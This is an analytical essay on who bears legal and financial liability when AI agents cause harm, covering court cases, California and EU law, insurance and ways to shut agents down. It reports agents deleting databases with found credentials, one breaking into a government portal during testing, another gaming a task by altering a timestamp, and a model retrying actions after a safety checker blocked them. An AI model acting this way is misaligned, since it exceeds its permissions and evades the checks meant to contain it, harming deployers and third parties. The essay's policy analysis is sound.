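The two results can be reconciled because Air Canada controlled its own fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answer against them, whereas the Chinese developer could not check every fact about every university. On that reasoning, a deployer's legal position is weakest when its agent makes mistakes about the deployer's own prices, policies or accounts.

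### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination. Several US anti-discrimination laws cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was an agent.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed that argument to proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those alleging that the software disadvantaged protected groups in practice. On the facts Mobley alleged, the software did more than apply employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

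The legal agent in this case is Workday, the company, not its software. An employer's control over Workday is hard to establish because the employer cannot inspect the vendor's scoring rules. Chang replies that employers can still switch features off, overrule a recommendation or end the contract, and that a right of control counts even if unused. That test seems too broad by itself, because customers can end most supply contracts. Chang narrows it by asking whether the vendor takes a substantial part in the decision, which would exclude a company that only supplies a database.

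The case has moved slowly since then:

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a group action, so that applicants could be told and choose to join |
| June 2026 | Lin largely rejected Workday's attempt to dismiss the amended lawsuit, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports |
| July 2026 | She refused to let Workday appeal before the case ended, according to Morse (2026), in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit* |
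| September 2026 | The applicants asked to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as class actions |
| 10 November 2026 | Workday opposed the class actions and asked Lin to break up the age group |
| 9 March 2027 | Hearing on both requests |

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them. Applicants also described the same rejections and silence whether they applied to the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature or the nearly 500 that had not. If that is accurate, a rejection alone is poor evidence that the software caused it. An employer's log of which features ran on each application would be far better evidence.

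No court has found that Workday's software discriminated. The employers who deployed it are not defendants in *Mobley v. Workday*, so the case matters more to vendors than to deployers, although Baker Botts' *When AI Agents Misbehave* cites it as a sign that courts will hold deployers accountable. Even if Mobley wins, the ruling may not extend far beyond laws that expressly cover agents, and no similar law covers an AI agent that deletes a database.

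### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon tried to block the assistant, told Perplexity by letter to stop, and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. A district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled that order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the result depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to and receives instructions from Perplexity's servers, which never contact Amazon directly. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

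JOLT Digest contrasts this with the district judge's view that the provider is like a friend the user sends to the shop, and the friend needs the shop's permission too. The appeals court also worried that Amazon's reading could make it a crime for ordinary people to use an assistant.

The Ninth Circuit declined to reconsider on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as relying more on contract law than on hacking law. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a judge dismissed part of that complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The mobile version may connect to Amazon differently, which would matter a great deal under the appeals court's reasoning.

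The August ruling interprets "access" in only one statute and does not decide negligence or contract claims. It could expose users to more contract claims, because if the user counts as the one visiting the site, the user may also be the one breaking its terms. The ruling also helps little with the Hugging Face intrusion, where no customer had sent the agents. A claim under the anti-hacking law would have to show intent there, and no court has decided how to prove intent when software breaks in without a person directing it to.

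### What AB 316 changes in California

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has applied to anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used. These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still use any other defence, including evidence that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

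The act gives claimants no new right to sue. If an agent deletes a Californian company's records, the agent's vendor can no longer avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent chose to do it, but the company still has to prove that the vendor was careless. The vendor can reply that the company gave the agent a credential with too much access.

The banned defence may be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A company that says nobody could have predicted what its agent did is arguing about foreseeability, which the act allows, but it comes close to blaming the agent's autonomy. Two business groups feared that the bill could exclude any evidence about an AI system's behaviour, but the final amendments, in September 2025, made clear that it would not. Baker Botts writes that companies can no longer argue that they lacked control over an agent's decisions, but the act's text does not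 go that far. Another Baker Botts note calls the prohibition narrow but targeted, which seems right.

*AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill, found no case in which the banned defence had succeeded. The act will therefore probably have little direct effect on verdicts, though it may save claimants the cost of fighting that defence. The analysis also warned that public agencies that use AI could face more lawsuits and higher insurance costs.

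### Dividing the PocketOS loss

No court has divided the loss from the PocketOS deletion. The chain of parties runs from the drivers and rental firms through PocketOS to its suppliers, Cursor (the agent), Anthropic (the model) and Railway (the storage). The figures that follow are invented to show the method and are not estimates of the real loss or anyone's real costs.

US courts sometimes judge carelessness with a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is due when

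B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. Suppose a deletion costs PocketOS and its customers $300,000 in total and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then $3,000 a year. A precaution that prevents only part of this loss is due if it costs less than the part it prevents.

| Who could act | Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented | Due? |
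|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental firms | Print the next day's bookings every evening | $8,000 | $1,500 | No |
| PocketOS | Keep a daily copy in a separate account | $1,200 | $2,700 | Yes |
| PocketOS | Pay someone to watch everything the agent does | $60,000 | $2,850 | No |
| Cursor | Block deletion of storage during test work | $100 | $1,500 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Train the model to stop when a credential fails | $200 | $1,200 | Yes |
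| Railway | Delay deletions requested by programs | $50 | $2,700 | Yes |

The table shows only PocketOS's share of the suppliers' costs, which is low because one change protects many customers. On these figures, four companies omitted a precaution they should have taken. But the precautions overlap. If Railway delays deletions, the expected loss falls to $300 a year, and PocketOS's separate copy would then prevent at most $300 of loss for $1,200. The copy might still be worth having in case Railway failed in some other way.

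The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested putting the loss on the cheapest avoider, meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In this example that is Railway. In the real incident, Railway already delayed deletions made through its website, which gives this view some support. It later added the same delay for deletions made by programs, though US courts generally don't accept a later fix as proof of earlier carelessness.

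Railway could point out that some customers need to erase data immediately, and that PocketOS left a powerful token in a file its agent could read. Anthropic could add that it had no way of knowing what the token allowed. Cursor's position is harder to judge without an explanation of why its guardrails failed.

The Hand test also leaves some victims without compensation. If everyone takes every precaution the test requires and a deletion still happens, nobody was negligent. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Strict liability would make someone pay even if nobody was negligent.

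### How standard terms move the loss

Contracts can override this division. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from another, and an indemnity obliges one party to cover claims made against the other. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. That cap is common in software contracts generally.

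Suppose a court finds Railway 45% at fault for a $300,000 loss, PocketOS 30%, Cursor 20% and Anthropic 5%. PocketOS lost $60,000 of that, and 40 rental firms, which each pay PocketOS $2,000 a year, lost the other $240,000. PocketOS pays Railway $6,000 a year and Cursor $500, and has no direct contract with Anthropic. In the last two columns, the rental firms can sue only PocketOS, and PocketOS has no claim against Anthropic.

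| Who bears the loss | By share of fault | Suppliers cap liability at a year's fees | PocketOS does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | $135,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Cursor | $60,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Anthropic | $15,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PocketOS | $90,000 | $293,500 | $133,500 |
| Rental firms | $0 | $0 | $160,000 |

With all the caps in place, the rental firms bear more than half the loss, even though they were not required to take any precautions. The caps also give the suppliers less reason to be careful. A hypothetical $100 precaution by Cursor would prevent $1,500 of expected loss but save Cursor only $2.50 in expected damages. Cursor might still take it to protect its reputation.

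Indemnities can shift more of the loss to customers. If PocketOS had agreed to indemnify Railway against claims by PocketOS's customers, and a rental firm found a way to sue Railway directly, PocketOS would have to cover that claim as well. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that the updated commercial terms of one of the largest AI providers make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

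Courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, with exceptions for fraud, deliberate harm and, in many places, gross negligence. AB 316 doesn't affect these caps, because a company relying on one isn't claiming that the AI acted autonomously. Caps bind only those who agreed to them, so a third party such as Hugging Face could sue in negligence for its full loss, while PocketOS, a paying customer, might recover only a year's fees. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher cap on lost data, which some software suppliers already offer.

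### Kolt's objection and the replies to it

According to a summary by Baker Botts, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (not Mohanty's paper of the same title) that the usual remedies for untrustworthy agents work poorly on AI. Employers can encourage loyalty with bonuses, monitor staff, and sue or dismiss those who break the rules. But pay doesn't motivate software, nobody can sue an AI agent, and people struggle to monitor decisions made very fast and for reasons they can't interpret. Kolt proposes involving affected people in designing agents, making agents' decisions visible, and allocating liability clearly.

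Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that because AI has no intentions, the law should hold the people and companies behind it to objective standards of care. If Cursor had to pay the full cost of deletions made by its agent, it would have an incentive to block them whether or not the agent cared about money. Training also gives a model something like incentives, but a developer can easily reward the wrong behaviour, as OpenAI did when an agent took control of a machine to change a timestamp.

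The argument about monitoring is only partly convincing. Agents work faster than any supervisor can read, but a gateway can check each action automatically, and a good log records far more of what an agent does than an employer knows about most employees' work. Judging whether an unusual action was justified remains difficult and may still require a person.

Kolt is right that a court cannot deter an agent by threatening to punish it. A deployer can revoke the agent's credentials to prevent further harm, but that doesn't compensate anyone. Compensation has to come from a company, so liability works only if the company has the money or insurance to pay.

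### What existing insurance covers

Most policies in use were written with people and ordinary software in mind, and many do not mention AI. Coverage varies with the wording, but the usual position on a loss like PocketOS's would be roughly this:

| Policy | What it usually covers | A deletion by the company's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries and damage to physical property | Probably not, because most policies exclude data |
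| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' claims that a technology service failed | Probably covers the rental firms' claims |
| Cyber | Restoring data and lost income after a security failure, and sometimes after any system failure | Depends on whether the policy covers accidents as well as attacks |
| Crime | Theft and fraudulent transfers | No, because nobody stole anything |

The hardest dispute could be over the cyber policy. PocketOS had authorised the agent to work on its systems, but not to use that token or delete live data. An insurer might say there was no security breach, since the system accepted a valid credential. PocketOS would have a stronger claim under a policy that also covered system failures, provided the outage lasted longer than the waiting period, which is often eight to twelve hours.

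In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. Suppose an agent running a building's heating turns it off in midwinter, and the pipes burst and flood a neighbour's shop. A general liability policy might pay for the damage to the shop, but with the exclusion it might not. The exclusion would have made little difference to PocketOS, because general liability policies seldom cover data anyway.

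The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. This exclusion could remove the cover most likely to pay PocketOS's customers. A company that uses agents therefore needs to check its professional and cyber policies, as well as its general policy, at each renewal.

### New policies and the price of safety

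Other companies besides the one behind the AIUC-1 standard arrange insurance specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla began offering policies with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025.

A buyer needs to check what triggers a payment. Some policies pay when a system's performance falls below an agreed level, for example if the share of refunds it handles correctly drops from 95% to 85%. That suits gradual decline, but a policy based only on average performance would not pay if an agent completed 9,999 tasks properly and deleted a database on the next one, because its success rate would still be 99.99%.

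Insurers could reward safer deployers with lower premiums. In the earlier invented example, a 1% chance of a $300,000 loss gives an expected loss of $3,000. If PocketOS insured the whole amount and the insurer added 40% for its costs and profit, the premium would be $4,200. A separate daily copy of the database would cut the expected loss to $300 and the premium to $420. PocketOS would then spend $1,200 on the copy and save $3,780 in premiums.

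This works only if the insurer checks that the copy exists and that PocketOS can restore it. Insurers have done similar things before. They helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s, and many cyber insurers started requiring stronger login checks after ransomware losses rose around 2020. An insurer of agents could ask for credentials with narrow permissions, outside logs and recovery drills, or rely on an auditor who had tested them.

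The main obstacle is that insurers have little data on losses. If an insurer covers 100 similar companies for a year and receives no claims, the yearly chance of a loss could plausibly be as high as 3%. For a $300,000 loss, the fair annual premium, before the insurer's costs, could be anything from almost nothing to about $9,000. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 company-years without a claim, and the models would have changed several times by then. Published incidents, most of them from tests, don't supply the missing data.

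Insurers also depend on most customers not claiming at once. If 1,000 independent customers each had a 1% chance a year of losing $300,000, an insurer would expect about ten claims a year, costing $3 million in total, and would seldom see more than 20. But suppose all 1,000 used the same model, and there was a 1% chance each year that a faulty update would cause every one of them that loss. The average cost would still be $3 million a year, but the insurer would owe $300 million in the year it happened. It could limit how many customers it covers on one model or buy reinsurance, but if a few models dominate the market, the reinsurers would face the same problem.

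Some losses would also exceed what the responsible company owns. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs an agent with a 1% yearly chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the start-up can lose at most $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000. It has no financial reason to spend $100,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk.

Compulsory insurance would help if the required cover were large enough. With a $5 million limit, the insurer's expected payment would be $50,000, so even if the premium matched the risk exactly, the company might not save enough on it to justify the $100,000 precaution. The limit would have to be above $10 million, ignoring the insurer's own costs, and a small company might not be able to afford that cover or find anyone to sell it.

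The US government requires nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. A similar fund for AI developers could compensate victims when a single company could not. But nuclear operators owe the same maximum contribution per reactor regardless of who caused the accident, so a fund like this would give AI developers little extra reason to be careful.

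## Strict liability and proposed criminal offences

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will extend strict liability to software, including AI agents, from 9 December 2026. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone proves carelessness. The directive replaces one from 1985 that left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

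The new rules cover products that companies place on the EU market or put into service from that date, so an agent already on sale stays under the old ones. But an update can legally make existing software a new product if the update increases the danger and changes what the software does in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee. Moving an agent to a much more capable model might qualify, though most updates probably won't.

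### Manufacturers, defects and updates

Software is a product under the directive even if customers only use it over the internet. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. If a company sells a household agent built on another firm's model and the model is defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company. A company that substantially modifies an agent and puts it into service also becomes its manufacturer. For products from outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU can also be liable, so an injured consumer doesn't have to sue abroad.

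The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, the other products it will work with, and any ability to learn. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a manufacturer that designs a product that can behave unexpectedly remains liable for its harmful behaviour. A manufacturer could not make an unsafe agent safe just by warning users that it may delete files.

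Claimants still have to prove a defect. If a user tells an agent to empty a folder and it does, the product isn't defective. An agent that empties the wrong folder once in 100,000 tasks is a harder case, because the court has to decide what error rate the public should accept. The court may well ask whether a confirmation step would have been easy to add, which is close to what courts ask in negligence cases. But under strict liability the court is judging the product, so proof that the manufacturer's staff were careful is no defence.

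A manufacturer can usually avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product left its control, unless the cause was its own update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates, as the maker of an agent almost always can. The manufacturer is not responsible if the owner failed to install an update.

There is also a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. After the incidents of 2025 and 2026, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have known agents sometimes use credentials they happen to find.

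### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to compile the material in a form the claimant can understand. The directive also lets claimants rely on several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

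| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
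| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption may matter most for agents, because the European Union's example of excessive difficulty is a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The second presumption could help claimants when an agent kept no log, because it covers the lack of a logging function that the law required. However, the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so claimants cannot rely on them yet.

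### Three kinds of loss

| Who loses what | Likely claim under the directive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer whose agent deletes family photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective | The directive covers the destruction of private data |
| A company whose agent deletes its customer database | No | Only people can claim, and business data is excluded |
| A person whose agent buys a €900 ticket for the wrong day | No | Purely financial loss is excluded |

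Suppose a recovery firm charges the consumer €450 to get the photographs back. She can claim all of it, because the directive drops the old €500 threshold for property damage. If she can restore them from a backup at no charge, she has no material loss to claim. If they are permanently lost, national law decides whether she gets compensation for the distress.

Her claim would fail if she also used the photographs in a freelance business, because the directive's recitals exclude data with any professional use. Property is excluded only if it was used exclusively for professional purposes, a rule that Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) mistakenly applies to data. If a defective agent ruined a laptop that a sole trader used partly for work, the trader could claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it.

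PocketOS and the rental firms would have had no claim under the directive. The traveller with the wrong ticket would have had none either, because she lost money but suffered no injury or damage to property or private data. If she had suffered such harm, she could have recovered money lost as a result, such as wages missed while injured. The directive also excludes discrimination and privacy breaches that cause no other covered damage, so it would not help a job applicant in Derek Mobley's position.

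These limits exclude most of the serious incidents publicly reported so far, because the victims in the PocketOS, Hugging Face and Services Australia cases were organisations. Those organisations have to rely on claims in contract or negligence.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and at least five of the 27 have adopted their laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and 12 other countries as having draft laws. Germany published its act on 27 October, and Latvia's parliament passed its law two days later, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. The total may be higher because the Dutch and Slovak bills were also well advanced.

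Other countries will miss the deadline. The Riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed start of Sweden's law. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not even published a draft, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim against the state for the delay.

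National laws also differ in ways that could affect claims about agents. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can order third parties to disclose evidence. A consumer who sues the seller of an agent could therefore seek evidence from the model's developer. But third parties can refuse to reveal their trade secrets, and their refusal does not lead the court to presume that the product was defective.

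### The dispute over the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of the victims whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) traces the proposal to a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament warned that ordinary liability rules did not suit robots that learn and act unpredictably. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 during a drive to simplify EU law.

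Under the draft, claimants would still have had to show fault, so it did not create strict liability. But courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did.

On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner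 responsible for technology, had also said that the act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

The AI Act sets safety duties and lets authorities fine companies that break them. This may prevent some harm, but the fines do not compensate victims, such as the owner of a deleted database. The Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable in the same way as other manufacturers. Reviving the 2022 draft would not achieve this, because victims would still have to prove fault.

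The gap Van Sparrentak raises about testing is clearer. A manufacturer is not liable under the Product Liability Directive if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. OpenAI could probably claim this exemption for the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal, even if the victim had been a European consumer. Concern about such gaps seems to extend beyond the left. In an interview with Jahangir, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, names Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right, among those who have raised them.

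### Italy's decree and the UK proposal

Italy has adopted some of these ideas. Its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, makes other claims, including contract claims, easier to win, but it does not create strict liability. A court can order the other side to disclose logs, risk documents and information about human oversight. Mondaq reports that if a party refuses without good reason to produce documents the AI Act requires, the court can treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. Someone outside the case who refuses faces a penalty of €1,500 to €10,000, which is unlikely to deter a large AI developer.

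When a claim rests on a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage unless the defendant shows otherwise. This presumption will be more useful once the act's main duties for high-risk systems apply. An Italian company in PocketOS's position might not benefit even then, because a coding agent is probably not high-risk. The disclosure rules could still help that company find out what happened.

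The decree also lets victims sue the responsible party's insurer directly, which helps most when the responsible company has little money. A potential claimant can ask whether there is a policy, and the other side has 30 days to provide the details. The insurer pays only up to the policy's limit and can still raise policy defences that arose before the accident.

The UK is at an earlier stage. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability rules. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report should follow in late 2027. The government will then decide whether to legislate. In the meantime, British companies that sell agents to EU consumers will be subject to the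 directive's rules.

### Arguments for and against strict liability

The main argument for strict liability is that it gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm even when victims cannot prove carelessness. Suppose 100,000 people use a household agent, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of losing files that cost €400 to recover. The expected harm is €40,000 a year. A confirmation step costing €15,000 a year would prevent €32,000 of it. If the manufacturer pays for all the harm, it saves money by adding the step. If only one victim in ten can prove carelessness, the step saves the manufacturer only €3,200 a year, which is less than the step costs.

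Strict liability has this effect only if victims make claims. Few people would sue over €400, and if only one in ten did, the manufacturer's incentive would be as weak as before. The directive lets someone bring claims on behalf of a group. For small losses, this could matter more than the change in the legal standard.

Victims also know far less than manufacturers about why an agent failed. The directive's disclosure rules and presumptions address this, but a legislature could add them to negligence law without strict liability, as Italy has largely done. The better argument for strict liability is that a developer may test a model properly and still release one that deletes the wrong files. Someone has to bear that loss, and the developer can spread it across all its customers.

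Small developers may find strict liability hardest to afford. A firm with ten staff could owe compensation for a defect it had taken every reasonable step to avoid, and its contracts cannot cap what it owes an injured consumer. Under the directive, a company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm, if the firm has fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover. But the larger company does not have to agree, and consumers can still sue the small firm directly. The EU argues that clearer rules will encourage people to adopt AI, while Kokalari's side expects more regulation to hold Europe back. Nobody can yet test either prediction for this directive, because it has not started to apply.

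Insurers may also refuse to cover the largest losses, such as those from a faulty update that deletes many users' files at once, and the directive does not allow national law to cap the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer could remove most of the risk from deleted files by building in a way to restore them free of charge. Injuries are a more serious problem for insurers because nobody can undo them.

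Another objection is that companies will disclose less if any admission can make them liable for damages, and that they may choose not to look for incidents, as they may with reporting deadlines. Negligence law creates a similar problem, because an internal warning can prove that the company knew of a danger and ignored it. Such a warning matters less under strict liability, since the claimant doesn't need to prove carelessness. Court-ordered disclosure helps only after a victim has learned enough to sue, so it cannot replace a duty to report incidents.

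The case for strict liability is strong for consumer agents, whose makers control the updates and whose users can do little to check them. It is weaker between companies that can negotiate over risk and control their own credentials and backups. Outsiders such as Hugging Face are more like consumers because they never agreed to the risk, but the directive does not cover them. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and a law of that kind might cover these outsiders.

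### Why the Medicare breach led to no prosecution

HeadTopics gives two different reasons why nobody has faced charges over the OpenAI agent that entered Services Australia's statistics portal. It says the agent broke no existing law. It also reports that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The police explanation does not settle whether there was an offence.

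The agent's break-in may not have been a criminal offence. Under Australia's Criminal Code, the basic offence of accessing restricted data applies only to a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. An agent is not a legal person, and no published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI told it to break in. But a company can be treated as intending something it tacitly permitted, including through its culture, so investigators would need to establish what OpenAI's staff knew about similar behaviour before June. Without a police investigation, "no law broken" is a plausible legal opinion that no court has tested.

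Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to stop companies from arguing that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The Attorney-General's and Home Affairs departments will work with the police on possible criminal penalties for the worst breaches of AI regulation, including the failure-to-prevent offence that ministers have agreed to consider.

### How a failure-to-prevent offence works

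Such offences are modelled on bribery law. Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew about the bribe. The company can escape conviction by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

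The defence can be difficult to establish. In 2018, a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a British refurbishment company with about 30 employees, even though the company had itself reported the bribery to the police. The jury rejected its argument that a small, local business did not need elaborate procedures.

In bribery cases, the company's offence depends on a crime committed by a person. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so an offence covering AI agents would have to define the harmful event itself, for example as access to someone else's system that would be criminal if a person did it knowingly. The law would also have to specify who must prevent the event, because the developer trains the model but the deployer may have supplied the credential that made the harm possible.

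Italy has taken a more limited approach. Its new offences cover companies that deliberately omit required safeguards or human oversight from high-risk AI systems, if the omission endangers life or safety. Grossly negligent developers can also be guilty. A company can be fined 600 to 1,000 "quotas" (roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million at the usual value of a quota) and banned from public contracts. Prosecutors must identify a specific missing safeguard, which gives companies clearer notice of what they have to do. But a company that installs every required safeguard could still let an agent cause harm in a way the rules' drafters did not foresee.

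Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the hardest issue would be deciding what counts as reasonable precautions. An incident alone is weak evidence of how careful a company was. A careful developer that runs 20 million tests a year, each with a one in 10 million chance of a break-in, should expect two break-ins a year. A careless developer whose risk per test is 100 times higher, but which runs only 10,000 tests a year, has about a 10% chance of having any. Prosecutors who looked only at incidents would usually pursue the careful company.

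A court would therefore have to examine the precautions. The UK government publishes guidance on preventing bribery, and companies have years of practice to compare, but there is no equivalent agreement on how to control agents. Written policies would be weaker evidence than an outsider's test confirming that an isolated environment was isolated, or records of how staff responded to an alarm. By that standard, OpenAI's decision to continue its ExploitGym test after the alert of 27 June would be hard to defend.

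It makes sense for the company to carry the burden of proof, because it holds the records. But a criminal conviction is a severe penalty for misjudging precautions that nobody has defined. If Australia creates the offence, it should publish the expected precautions first and update them as models change. It could also treat prompt reporting as evidence in the company's favour.

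## How an agent is shut down

Shutting down an agent can limit harm while the agent is still running, whereas compensation and prosecution come afterwards. How much harm a shutdown prevents depends on where in the system it takes effect. If an electricity company's agent for refunding customers after a billing error began paying the wrong people, someone could halt it in six places.

### Six places to stop an agent

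| Where the stop acts | What halts | What may keep running | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model's next steps, if it complies | The command in progress, scheduled refunds, other agents | Nobody |
| Harness | Further tool calls in that session | Scheduled refunds, agents in other harnesses | The person using the session |
| Credentials | New requests made with them | Requests already accepted, work under other credentials | Any software that shares them |
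| Network | Traffic to the blocked systems | Work on the agent's own machine, jobs at the bank | Other software on the same connection |
| Host machine | Every program on it | Copies on other machines, jobs at the bank | Everyone else using the machine |
| Developer's service | The model's output, for one job or for all customers | Programs the agent has already started | Potentially every customer |

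An instruction works only if the model reads it and complies. Models usually read new messages between steps, so a command the model is already running will finish. Clear orders can still work. Anthropic replayed the point at which Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company's system, and in about 69% of replays the model went on to act on it, often just by reading it. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut that share to about 23%, and a forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. But Replit's agent deleted a database despite Lemkin's repeated orders to change nothing.

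The harness can stop carrying out tool calls regardless of what the model writes. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI has a monitor that can pause a long session until the user reviews the case and decides whether to continue. Pausing the session is a stronger control than blocking single actions. Anthropic calculated that the action checker in Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident where the model published malicious software. In reruns, the model often responded to a block by trying something similar. Claude Code asks the user what to do after three denials in a row.

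Revoking a credential takes effect in the system the agent is using, so it can work even when the harness is faulty. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket advises giving each agent its own key and revoking it on the provider's platform. If the refund agent shared a key with the billing software, revoking that key would stop the bills too. If the agent had found a second credential, as the PocketOS agent did, revoking the first would not be enough.

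Blocking network access is one of the few ways a system owner can stop an agent that someone else runs. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, thinks a universal kill switch is nearly impossible to build. He recommends that companies control their own agents and use ordinary cyber defences to keep out other agents.

Switching off or isolating the host machine stops everything on it, including programs the agent started. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts that in July the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during its tests, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But many cloud systems automatically replace a machine that fails, so the company must also turn off the software that would start a new copy. Cutting the power can destroy evidence in the machine's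 memory, which is a reason to isolate the machine first if there is time.

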